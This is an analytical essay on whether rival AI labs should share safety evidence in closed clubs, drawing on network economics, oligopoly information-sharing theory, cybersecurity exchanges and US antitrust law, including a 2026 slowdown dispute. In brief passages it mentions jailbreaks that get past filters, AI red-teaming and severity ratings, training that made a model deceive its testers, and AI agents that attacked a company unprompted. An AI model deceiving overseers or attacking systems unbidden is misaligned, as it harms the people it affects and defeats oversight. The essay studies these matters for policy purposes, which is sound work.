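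In the four-lab example, let t be the fraction of a signal's precision that survives when a lab with a different kind of model uses it. In a mixed pair, the well-informed lab then has a precision of 4 + t and the less-informed lab has 1 + 4t. At t = 1 this is Pin's model, and at t = 0 the partners learn nothing from each other. Leaving aside the penalty for acting differently, sorted pairs have the lower total error when t is below about 0.46. So if findings lose a bit more than half their precision between different kinds of model, similar labs should pair up.

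However, at a link cost of 0.02, one club of all four labs still beats sorted pairs as long as t is above about 0.11. When the link cost is low, a finding's limited relevance is a good reason to exclude the other labs only if the finding is almost useless to them.

Sorting could also help keep labs honest. Members of Pin's cliques tell the truth because they all end up wanting the same action. Labs with different models may want different actions, and if they also want to match each other, each could gain by pulling its partner towards its own position. They might then exaggerate, like the agents at the ends of Pin's line. A club of labs with similar models would avoid this temptation, which would be a reason for sorting that Pin's model lacks. However, the labs would have to sort by type of model rather than by how much they know.

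FAR.AI's work suggests that knowledge of how to protect one model is useful for protecting others, at least among leading models from different companies. It reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences exist, and its published minimum standard for safeguards consists entirely of defences other developers already use. This evidence doesn't provide an estimate of t, and it doesn't cover developers whose models are much weaker.

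Even those developers may need the finding later, when their own models reach the same level, so its limited relevance now is a reason only to delay sharing it with them. The Frontier Model Forum intends to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the findings were useful only to its members.

### Evidence that overlaps or fits together

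The remaining defence concerns how different labs' evidence combines. Pin assumes independent errors, while Chade and Eeckhout allow correlated ones. In their model, someone divides experts into teams of a fixed size k, each team pools its signals, and it loses the square of its error. (They assume that experts report honestly.) They prove that a team's expected squared error is 1/(σ + B), where B measures how informative the team's signals are together:

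B = [(1 + (k − 2)ρ) × Σxᵢ − 2ρ × Σ√(xᵢxⱼ)] / [(1 − ρ)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)].

Here xᵢ is the precision of expert i, ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, and the second sum runs over every pair in the team. For a team of two, the index simplifies to

B = (x₁ + x₂ − 2ρ√(x₁x₂)) / (1 − ρ²).

With no correlation, B is the sum of the precisions, and returns diminish as in Pin's model. If every member of one team is better than every member of another, swapping a member of each raises the total, so the best arrangement never has two such teams. When experts work in pairs, the best should work with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Larger teams should have total precisions that are as equal as possible. For example, six experts with precisions of 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 10 should form one team of 1, 4 and 10 and another of the three 5s.

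If labs use the same tests or hire people with the same training, they will miss the same dangers, and their errors will be positively correlated. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 between any two of the four labs. The index for the top pair falls from 8 to 5.3, for the bottom pair from 2 to 1.3, and for a mixed pair from 5 to 4. A well-informed lab already has a precision of 4 on its own, so it learns nothing from a less-informed partner. Yet mixed pairs' advantage in total error grows from 0.222 to 0.373, because the less-informed labs still gain so much. Correlated errors therefore give the well-informed labs a stronger motive to exclude the others and also make the exclusion more wasteful.

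This changes if only the leaders share blind spots and the other labs' errors are independent. When the correlation between the two leaders' errors is above 0.6, each leader learns more from a less-informed lab than from the other leader, so the closed club no longer appeals even to its members.

Negative correlation gives more support to the case for a closed club, because errors in opposite directions cancel when labs pool their evidence. Chade and Eeckhout find that sorting can then be best. But it is best for every mix of experts only if the prior is more than ten times as precise as the best possible team, and at that point the experts hardly matter. In the four-lab example with a correlation of −0.5, sorted pairs have the lower total error once σ is above 44, but the difference is never more than 0.0002.

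One of Chade and Eeckhout's examples favors exclusivity, even without assuming that the experts' information is correlated. Suppose six experts have precisions of 2, 2, 7, 7, 8 and 10, and the teams can differ in size. The best division puts the two best experts, 8 and 10, in a closed club and the other four in a second team, so that each team has a total precision of 18. Chade and Eeckhout count one payoff per team and Pin counts one per member, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to Pin's model. Still, it suggests that a small club of the best-informed labs may do little harm if the labs outside it share with each other on a large enough scale.

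Some evidence is valuable only in combination. One lab might know a phrasing that gets past a common type of filter, and another might know that models behind such filters can plan a dangerous experiment. Neither finding looks very alarming until someone puts them together. Economists call such signals *complementary*. *Higher Order Information Complementarities and Polarization* (Segura-Rodriguez, 2019) studies people who pay for each link and whose signals are equally precise but may be correlated in any way. As long as nobody is exactly indifferent between two sets of partners, the only stable network consists of separate cliques. The paper also shows that any number of signals can be correlated so that a person who sees all of them learns the truth exactly, while anyone who sees fewer learns hardly more than from a single signal.

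This is a good argument against breaking up a clique whose members complete each other's evidence. Spreading them among other groups for the sake of equality would destroy nearly everything they knew together. But everyone's signal is equally precise in this model, so its cliques are not clubs of the best informed. The evidence that completes a lab's own could as easily be at a small lab with unusual users as at one of the leaders, and a lab can't always recognize which evidence that is before seeing it.

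All the calculations so far assume that extra accuracy becomes less valuable as a group gets more of it. If it became more valuable, sorting would be best. Chade and Eeckhout mention Kremer's (1993) model of production, in which a team's output depends on its workers' qualities multiplied together, so total output is highest when the best workers are on the same team.

Safety could work in a similar way if it depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose a lab avoids a disaster only if its expected squared error is below 0.15. In sorted pairs, the two well-informed labs have errors of 0.111 and avoid it, and the other two don't. In mixed pairs, all four have errors of 0.167 and none avoids it. If the threshold were slightly looser, at 0.17, mixed pairs would protect all four labs, while sorted pairs would still protect only two. One club of all four, with an error of 0.091, would protect everyone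 in both cases. The threshold argument therefore holds only if the threshold falls within a fairly narrow range and links are too costly to include everyone.

In *Pricing group membership*, Bandyopadhyay and Cabrales (2020) model people who join groups and contribute effort to a good that the whole group enjoys. A parameter α measures curvature, meaning how quickly the returns to effort diminish. They conclude that sorting people by how much they value the good gives more total welfare when α is below 1, and that mixing them gives more when it is above 1. Their formulas don't seem to support the claim about mixing. If two people value the good at 16, two value it at 2, and a planner sets each pair's effort, then with α = 2 total welfare is 21 for sorted pairs and 19.6 for mixed pairs. Sorting gives more because the planner can ask for more effort from a pair that values the good more.

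If labs tested their models more thoroughly when their partners did the same, a closed club might produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have. Pin's model leaves this effect out because it fixes each lab's precision. The effect may be a better defence of exclusivity than any argument about how existing evidence combines, but it is unclear whether labs respond to partners in this way.

### What someone would have to measure

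Whether the risk of leaks justifies a closed club depends on how often shared evidence escapes and how much harm each leak does. One tool for estimating the harm is a draft scale Anthropic has published for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system of this kind.

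A jailbreak's severity rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, this would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The harm from a leak can therefore fall quickly, and a club could keep revising its estimate of the risk of sharing more widely. These ratings don't cover the chance that a partner leaks the jailbreak. To estimate that, members would need records of who received which evidence and what later turned up outside the club.

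Transferability is probably the easiest of the three to measure. A consortium could run each lab's new attacks on other labs' models, inside and outside the club, and record how many still work. It could then check whether each lab's fixes work on those models too. FAR.AI has already shown that one team can attack several companies' models under the same conditions. If the share of attacks that transfer were close to zero or one, that would settle much of the disagreement, even though this share isn't the same as t.

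Relative harm, w, is harder to estimate. Anthropic's comparison with the tools that attackers already have is close to what we would need to estimate it, but someone would have to make that comparison for each hazard, and for the less-informed labs as well as the leaders. Even a good estimate of w wouldn't be enough, because the threshold it has to exceed depends on how much more the leaders know. That threshold is 3 in the four-lab example and 27 if the leaders know ten times as much, and nobody outside the labs can say which is closer to the truth.

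## The case that rival labs would hold back even inside a club

Pin's proof that members of a clique tell each other the truth depends on the assumption that no lab gains from another's mistakes. But labs compete for customers, staff and investors, so a lab may prefer that its competitors stay ignorant. If most members feel that way, they will share very little inside the club, and the labs outside will lose little by being excluded.

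To add rivalry to the four-lab example, suppose a lab gains r for every unit of a competitor's squared error, perhaps because some customers switch. At a link cost of 0.02, the two well-informed labs still prefer pairing up to staying alone as long as r is below about 0.78. But a well-informed lab will turn down a less-informed partner once r is above 0.04, because the partner's signal would lower the lab's error by only 0.033, while the lab's signal would lower the partner's error by 0.333. So even mild rivalry gives the well-informed labs another reason to exclude the others, but little reason to stop sharing with each other.

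They may still break the bargain. Suppose one of the two leaders withholds its signal while its partner keeps reporting. The partner's squared error rises by 0.089, and the withholding lab gains r times that. But the two labs now act differently, and Pin's penalty for this reduces the withholding lab's payoff by 0.089 × γ/(1 + γ), or half of 0.089 when γ = 1. With γ at that value, the lab gains overall if r is above 1/2. In a club of all four labs, the threshold falls to 1/6, because withholding sets back three competitors at once. And if labs don't care about matching their partners, so that γ is close to zero, almost any rivalry is enough to make them withhold.

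### When rivals gain by telling each other things

Economists studied this question in the 1980s with ordinary companies in mind. In their models, a few firms sell similar products, and each will receive private information about demand or its own costs. Each firm decides whether to share the information before it arrives. Any information a firm shares is true, and the firms compete after the sharing is done.

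Suppose firms must decide how much to produce without being sure how strong demand will be. A firm that alone knows demand will be strong can expand and still sell at a good price. If its rivals know too, they all expand and the price falls. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that the only equilibrium is for no firm to share anything, however closely the firms' signals about demand are correlated.

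If the firms set prices instead of quantities, the result reverses. A rival that hears demand is strong will raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that each of two competing firms that set prices does best to share, whatever the other does. He also found that when such firms choose quantities, withholding information is never best for society.

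The incentives reverse when the information is about a firm's own costs, as Gal-Or (1986) showed in *Information Transmission*. A firm that chooses quantities wants its rivals to know when its costs are low, because they will then produce less. Rivals will also produce more when they learn that its costs are high, but this hurts the firm less because it is selling less at such times. A firm that sets prices would rather not reveal its costs, because rivals who know they are low will cut their own prices just when the firm's profit on each sale is highest.

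| What is uncertain | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for everybody's product | Keep quiet | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Keep quiet |

Raith (1996), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, put nearly all of these models into one framework. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey chapter, explain the two effects he identified. Letting rivals learn more about a firm's own situation raises its expected profit. Letting them learn more about their own situation raises it if firms tend to move in the same direction, as they do with prices, and lowers it if one firm's expansion makes the others retreat. (Price-setters with private costs don't fit the formula in the survey, because it has no term for a firm's cost multiplied by its rival's price.)

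The survey also covers bargains in which a firm that withholds its own information loses access to everyone else's. Under such a bargain, firms profit from pooling information about common demand if their products are different enough. The products' similarity, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, must be below 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. This limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.29 for six.

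So economic theory doesn't support a general rule that rivals withhold information. Labs are also hard to place in one column of the table, since they both set prices for access to their models and decide how much computing capacity to build. And the economic models leave out copying. A firm can't lower its own costs merely by learning that its rival's are low, but a lab that learns how its rival trained a better model may be able to use the same method.

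### Firms with unequal information

Currarini and Feri's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (*Games*, 2021) comes closer to Pin's question, because its firms differ in how valuable their information is and choose whom to share it with. Total demand is the sum of several independent parts, and each firm observes one of them. Any two firms can make a binding agreement to swap what they observe before all the firms decide how much to produce.

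If k firms know a piece of information with variance v, it adds v/(k + 1)² to each one's expected profit (when each extra unit sold lowers the price by one). If two firms each have a piece with variance 36 and keep quiet, each gains 36/4 = 9. If they swap, each gains 36/9 = 4 from each of the two pieces, or 8 in total. Each firm gains 4 from its rival's information but loses 5 because the rival now knows its own.

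In the article, a network is stable if no firm wants to cut a single link and no two firms want to add one. By this test, an industry in which nobody shares is always stable, even if firms can pay each other to share. Other networks can be stable too, including one that is nearly the opposite of Pin's closed club. When the pieces of information differ in variance, the firms with the most valuable information can form a densely connected core that shares with everybody, while the others form small groups around it. The article's closing remarks describe the core firms as the less informed ones, but its proofs show the reverse.

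However, the core may break up. In the article's example, one firm's piece of information has a variance of 1, and the firm shares with four others, whose pieces have variances of 1/5, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/2. Its information adds 0.115 to its expected profit. If it cut all four links at once, this gain would rise to 0.25. The test does not cover that option because it allows a firm to drop only one link at a time.

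The same is true of every network in this model, because the firms in any linked group gain less in total from their information than they would if none of them shared it. At least one of them would therefore do better to cut all its links. By a test as strict as Pin's, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares.

That result depends on the pieces being independent. The survey describes an earlier finding by the same two economists for firms whose errors are correlated. Two such firms that swap signals can better predict what the outsiders know and will do, while the outsiders learn nothing. This can make sharing worthwhile even between firms with identical products, and the two firms gain more when they leave out more firms.

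### Free-riding on a partner's research

Labs that wish each other well may still share too little, because safety evidence takes money and staff to produce. Pin's model leaves this out because it treats the precision of each lab's information as fixed.

In the four-lab example, a small increase in precision is worth 1/(1 + S)² per unit to a lab, where S is the total precision it has access to. A well-informed lab on its own (S = 4) gains 1/25 per unit. Once it pairs with the other well-informed lab (S = 8), it gains only 1/81. Its partner also gains 1/81, but the lab doesn't count that gain when deciding how much to test.

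Suppose labs can choose their precision, and each unit costs a well-informed lab 1/25. A lab working alone would then choose a precision of 4. Two such labs in a pair would stop once they had 4 between them. Their squared error would be 0.2, the same as if each worked alone, so pairing would halve their combined research costs without making either lab safer. If they could commit to doing what is best for both, they would produce a total precision of about 6.1.

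A mixed pair is worse for the leader. A less-informed lab that would choose a precision of 1 on its own faces a cost of 1/4 per unit of precision. With a well-informed partner, it would do no testing, and the leader would get nothing in return for its evidence. Mixed pairs would still be better for the four labs together, because their errors would total 0.8, compared with 1.4 in sorted pairs. Free-riding therefore gives the leaders a stronger reason to exclude the others and makes that exclusion more wasteful.

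Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found much the same in a model of two companies protecting their computers. They assumed that neither company profits when attackers get into the other's systems, so commercial rivalry plays no part in the result. Each company's risk depends on what it spends on security and on the fraction of the other's results it receives.

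In the simplest case Gordon and colleagues consider, the results one company shares are a perfect substitute for the other's own security spending. Suppose each company would spend 10 on its own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends 6.67 and is exactly as secure as before. If one company openly stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending 10. The company that stopped still receives half of what its partner learns, so it needs to spend only 5. Both companies have this incentive to stop, and if both do, each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that when companies are free to choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything.

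They also show that sharing can change how secure the companies are when the two kinds of spending aren't perfect substitutes. With one formula for the risk, a company with 100 at stake lowers its chance of a breach from 10% to 5% when it receives results that cost its partner 3. With another, the company cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. It is still better off, because it saves more than it loses in expected damage. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, which for labs would include harm to most of the public.

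Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak that would put customers off. But sharing also makes customers trust its rival more, so the rival can raise its price, and then the firm can raise its own. Sharing and investment encourage each other. Firms share more when they are larger and, more surprisingly, when their products are closer substitutes, because a price war would then hurt them more.

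This model gives some reason to hope that close competitors will cooperate on safety, but part of their reward for sharing is higher prices, which might concern a competition authority. The result also depends on assuming that one firm's sharing raises demand for the other's product. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if sharing lowers that demand instead, neither firm shares anything.

### The record in cybersecurity

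Since 1998, the US government has encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing security information. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in January 2003 Next Generation Software Services, a security firm, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting flaws. The firm claimed that CERT had passed its reports to outsiders, including potential competitors.

Some of the most detailed figures on participation come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary exchange that a US agency runs for companies and public bodies. Members can send and receive technical signs of an attack in a form that computers read automatically. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, gives these numbers:

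| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of sharing depended on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal body that had shared about 9 million items left. It recovered in 2024, mainly because a cybersecurity platform joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

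These numbers are consistent with free-riding but don't prove it. A security platform with many customers sees far more attacks than an ordinary company does, so it would dominate the count even if everybody shared everything. The inspectors blamed the fall in membership on the agency's weak efforts to recruit and keep participants. They asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those ten called the exchange useful, but they were probably among the most satisfied.

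It is also an imperfect precedent for a club of labs. A member that shares nothing is much easier to notice in a group of six than in a group of 300. But a signal that a computer sends automatically takes much less effort to share than a report on a model's flaws, and it reveals less about the sender.

In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) analysed survey answers from 262 members of one information-sharing centre, measuring how often and how intensively they shared. The questionnaire went to all the centre's participants, according to a companion paper, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*. Mermoud and colleagues expected people to share more if they trusted the information they received and hoped for something in return, and less if sharing took a lot of effort. They report significant links between behaviour of this kind and sharing.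 But a survey of one centre's members can't show what causes people to share, and it leaves out everybody who never joined.

The survey does show something missing from the economic models, which is that the person who decides whether to send a report has interests that may differ from the company's. A safety researcher might want to warn a colleague at another lab while their own lab's lawyers would rather wait. Or managers might have signed an agreement while their staff are too busy to write anything up.

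### What could keep labs sharing

The companies in Gordon and colleagues' model meet only once, while labs deal with each other for years. In the earlier example, two companies each spend 6.67 while they share. A company that stops sharing saves 1.67 in the first period. If its partner responds by never sharing again, it then spends 10 in every later period, which is 3.33 more than if both had kept sharing. The company therefore gains nothing overall by stopping if it gives the next period at least a third as much weight as the current one.

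This works because the partner notices when a company withholds information. A company in that model gains nothing by withholding in secret, since its advantage comes from the partner's decision to spend more. But a lab that wants its competitor to do badly gains whether or not anybody notices, and a partner can't punish withholding that it can't detect. Repeated dealings are also a weaker safeguard when one lab expects to pull far ahead, because it will soon have little to lose if the others stop reporting to it.

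Evidence that partners can check helps in another way. Currarini and Feri's survey describes work on firms that already know their costs and can prove them. The firm with the lowest costs reveals them because it wants its rivals to know. The firms that stay silent now look worse on average, so the next best reveals its costs too, and so on until every firm has. Something similar could happen among labs if they all ran the same test of their safeguards, because a lab that reported nothing would look as if it had failed.

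The chain can break if rivals don't know whether a firm has any information to reveal, and labs may often not know this about each other. A partner can test a jailbreak it receives, but it can't check whether the sender is withholding a better one or ever looked for one. Silence would be much more revealing if members had agreed in advance which tests to run and when to finish them.

### Which evidence gives secrets away

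Perhaps the best reply is that much safety evidence has little commercial value. If a competitor can't use a finding to build a better product, a lab loses little by sharing it. The kinds of evidence differ a good deal in this respect, and a rough ordering might look like this:

| Evidence | What a competitor could learn | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| The methods of known attackers | Almost nothing about the model | Briefly, if at all |
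| A working jailbreak | Something about the lab's safeguards, little about its training | Until the lab fixes it |
| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | How strong the next product is | Until release, when others can test it |
| The cause of a fault that arose in training | The lab's methods and perhaps its data | Possibly for years |

A lab can often warn others of a danger without revealing its secrets. For example, it could report that a certain kind of training made a model deceive its testers, without saying exactly how the training was done or how much it improved the model. Whether that is enough depends on what the recipient has to do. Defending against a jailbreak usually takes the full details, but the sender loses little by sharing them. A lab trying to avoid a fault in training may also need to know exactly what the other lab did.

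Labs also have a reason to wait before sharing some kinds of evidence. Test results for an unreleased model lose most of their commercial value on the day of release. But by then they are also less useful as a warning, since competitors may have built models with the same abilities.

Labs also have a reason to withhold information that would embarrass them. Competitors may learn nothing about a lab's models from news of a break-in, but the news may still frighten the lab's customers and investors. Redacting the technical details won't help much, because the damage comes from people knowing that the break-in happened. The lab would have to trust its partners to keep quiet, which is hard when those partners would profit if the news got out.

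Members of a club could therefore exchange jailbreaks and reports on attackers every week while each withholds the evidence that matters most, its findings about training. The Frontier Model Forum's public account of its sharing agreement mentions jailbreaks and safety protocols but no test results for unreleased models, although the agreement covers dangerous capabilities. This fits the pattern, though it would fit others too.

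## The case that a safety club would act as a cartel

Rival labs have reasons to keep evidence from each other, but they also share an interest in competing less. In Pin's model, the loss from a closed club falls on labs that could have used its evidence. Critics concerned about market power worry instead about a loss to customers and new companies, which could be large even if the evidence were worthless.

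These two worries can call for opposite remedies, depending on what the members do together. Admitting every lab would end the waste in the four-lab example, at least when links take few resources to maintain. But if the members use the club to slow each other down, admitting every lab makes things worse, because customers then have no outside company to turn to.

### How a safety club could weaken competition

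Sharing evidence can weaken competition even if labs never agree to compete less. Suppose a lab has a new model ready. Waiting three months to release it would save $40 million, but the lab would lose $100 million in business if a rival launched first. If it thinks there is an even chance of that, the expected loss from waiting is $50 million, which is more than the saving, so it launches now. If the labs shared test results for unreleased models, the lab would wait when the results showed that no rival had a comparable model, and launch now otherwise. Releases would therefore come later on average.

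Common safety standards can also keep newcomers out. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. The tests might still be worth requiring, since a small company's model can be dangerous too. But the established labs have a reason to favour tests that suit their own methods. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs can't afford.

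Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, a US fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring) in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Steel conduit makers, facing new competition from plastic, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against one of the steel companies.

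Competitors can also agree to treat a standard as a maximum. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings for years about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The European Commission found in 2021 that they had used these meetings to agree not to clean the exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Labs could similarly agree not to adopt an expensive safeguard that each would otherwise feel pressure to adopt, which would make their models less safe.

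An agreement to slow development is the most direct way to reduce competition. Labs that race each other spend heavily without necessarily changing their ranking, so a joint slowdown would save them money whether or not their models were dangerous. If the models are dangerous, it would also make everybody safer, so the agreement alone doesn't show whether the labs made it for safety or to save money. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can read this as a description of a cartel, although supporters can read it as the reason labs might comply.

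The form of the limit affects who gains from it. If every lab may improve its models only at a certain rate, the leader stays ahead because no other lab may go faster to catch up. If labs must stop at a certain level of capability until their safeguards pass a test, the leader stops first and the others close the gap. A leading lab that wanted to protect its position would prefer the limit on rate.

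### How US law judges cooperation between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which requires the party suing to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the party suing can try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have done as well.

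Lawyers call an agreement a *naked restraint* if it does nothing except reduce competition. If two labs simply agree to release nothing before June, their agreement is much closer to a naked restraint than an agreement to test each other's safeguards would be. The testing produces information about the safeguards, even if the agreement limits what the labs may do with the results.

Labs could not count on danger to the public as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that low-priced engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that the rule of reason does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful, and that an industry which believes this should ask Congress for an exemption. Labs could argue that a slowdown improves their product, since safety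 is part of its quality, but the engineers had made a similar argument.

The Court has also dealt with a closed club for sharing information. In the 1940s, more than 1,200 newspapers pooled their news through the Associated Press. Its bylaws forbade members to supply this news to outsiders and made it hard for a member's local competitors to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court upheld an order against these rules. The club didn't have to accept every applicant, but it could no longer turn one away to protect a member from competition. The clubs in Pin's model exclude outsiders because the outsiders know too little to be worth linking to. This reason would probably be easier to defend in court, although a club of rivals might have both reasons.

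The legal risk therefore differs a good deal between the three things a safety club might do:

| Activity | How a court would probably judge it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaws, attacks and fixes | By the rule of reason, and usually as lawful | Details of unreleased products or prices; excluding competitors to weaken them |
| Setting common safety standards | By the rule of reason, and usually as lawful | Tests that suit the members' methods; a promise not to exceed the standard |
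| Agreeing to slow development or delay releases | Possibly as a naked restraint | The absence of any joint work that needs the delay |

Several existing routes give some protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind the automated exchange whose membership collapsed, lets companies share signs of cyberattacks and defences against them without breaking antitrust law. Congress made it temporary, and it lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. It might cover many jailbreaks and break-ins, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen is not obviously a cyber threat.

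The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their venture, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. Labs could study safeguards together under the act, but it wouldn't protect an agreement to delay their products.

Companies can also ask the government about a plan in advance. The Department of Justice issues *business review letters*, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, issues advisory opinions. Customers can still sue after either one is issued.

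Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. If Congress ordered every lab to slow down, the labs would not need an agreement with each other.

### The dispute of 2026

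For most of 2026, the public debate was much more about slowing AI development than about sharing evidence. In June, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI took a different view that week, writing that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

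Amodei's September essay went further than Anthropic's June statement. He argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

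The second step raises the antitrust questions. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that government mediation would help, and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported on 12 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Two days after the essay, Altman also said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This joint work appears to conflict with OpenAI's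 position in June, though the two are compatible if the companies were working only on safety methods and each still chose its own pace.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They claim their subscriptions are worth less as a result, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On behalf of a class of customers, they want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

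The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is unusual because it doesn't rely on leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to allege this, because a sincere agreement can also be illegal.

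Some of this evidence looks weaker than the plaintiffs suggest. Companies that act alike haven't necessarily agreed to, and a lab may lawfully follow a rival's example. Letting evaluators in is also different from slowing down. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the labs were cooperating, but several weeks of joint safety work don't necessarily involve a promise about release dates. The plaintiffs would also have to show that better models would have arrived sooner without the agreement. Still, a public offer can lead to an illegal agreement, and the lawsuit gives every lab a reason to have lawyers review what it tells competitors.

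The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US law protects such requests, even when companies make them together and the rules they want would hurt competitors. So a newcomer that could bring an antitrust suit against leading labs for writing a burdensome standard themselves generally can't sue them for persuading Congress to pass the same standard.

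That gap explains why some officials distrust the labs' requests for regulation as much as their requests for exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration was blunter in October, when it called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging," a business term for building barriers that keep competitors away. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would cover much more than a narrow waiver for certain conversations.

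Critics outside government have made similar points. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* in the *Washington Monthly*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still want safety talks to continue, and propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to want somebody else to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be wrong.

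Amodei (2026) anticipates the cartel accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic has long supported regulation, even when accused of trying to capture the regulators, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The best evidence for his sincerity is that Anthropic took the first step alone, since a company that only wanted a cartel would have little reason to let outside evaluators watch it. But evaluators who check one lab's safety practices can't tell whether a joint slowdown would also raise that lab's profits.

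The November essay also revises the second step, so that democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together. Amodei outlines legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law would remove much of the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would do less about barriers to entry, because a law can burden small companies just as a private standard can, unless Congress limits it to the few labs with the most capable models.

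### Would an exemption help?

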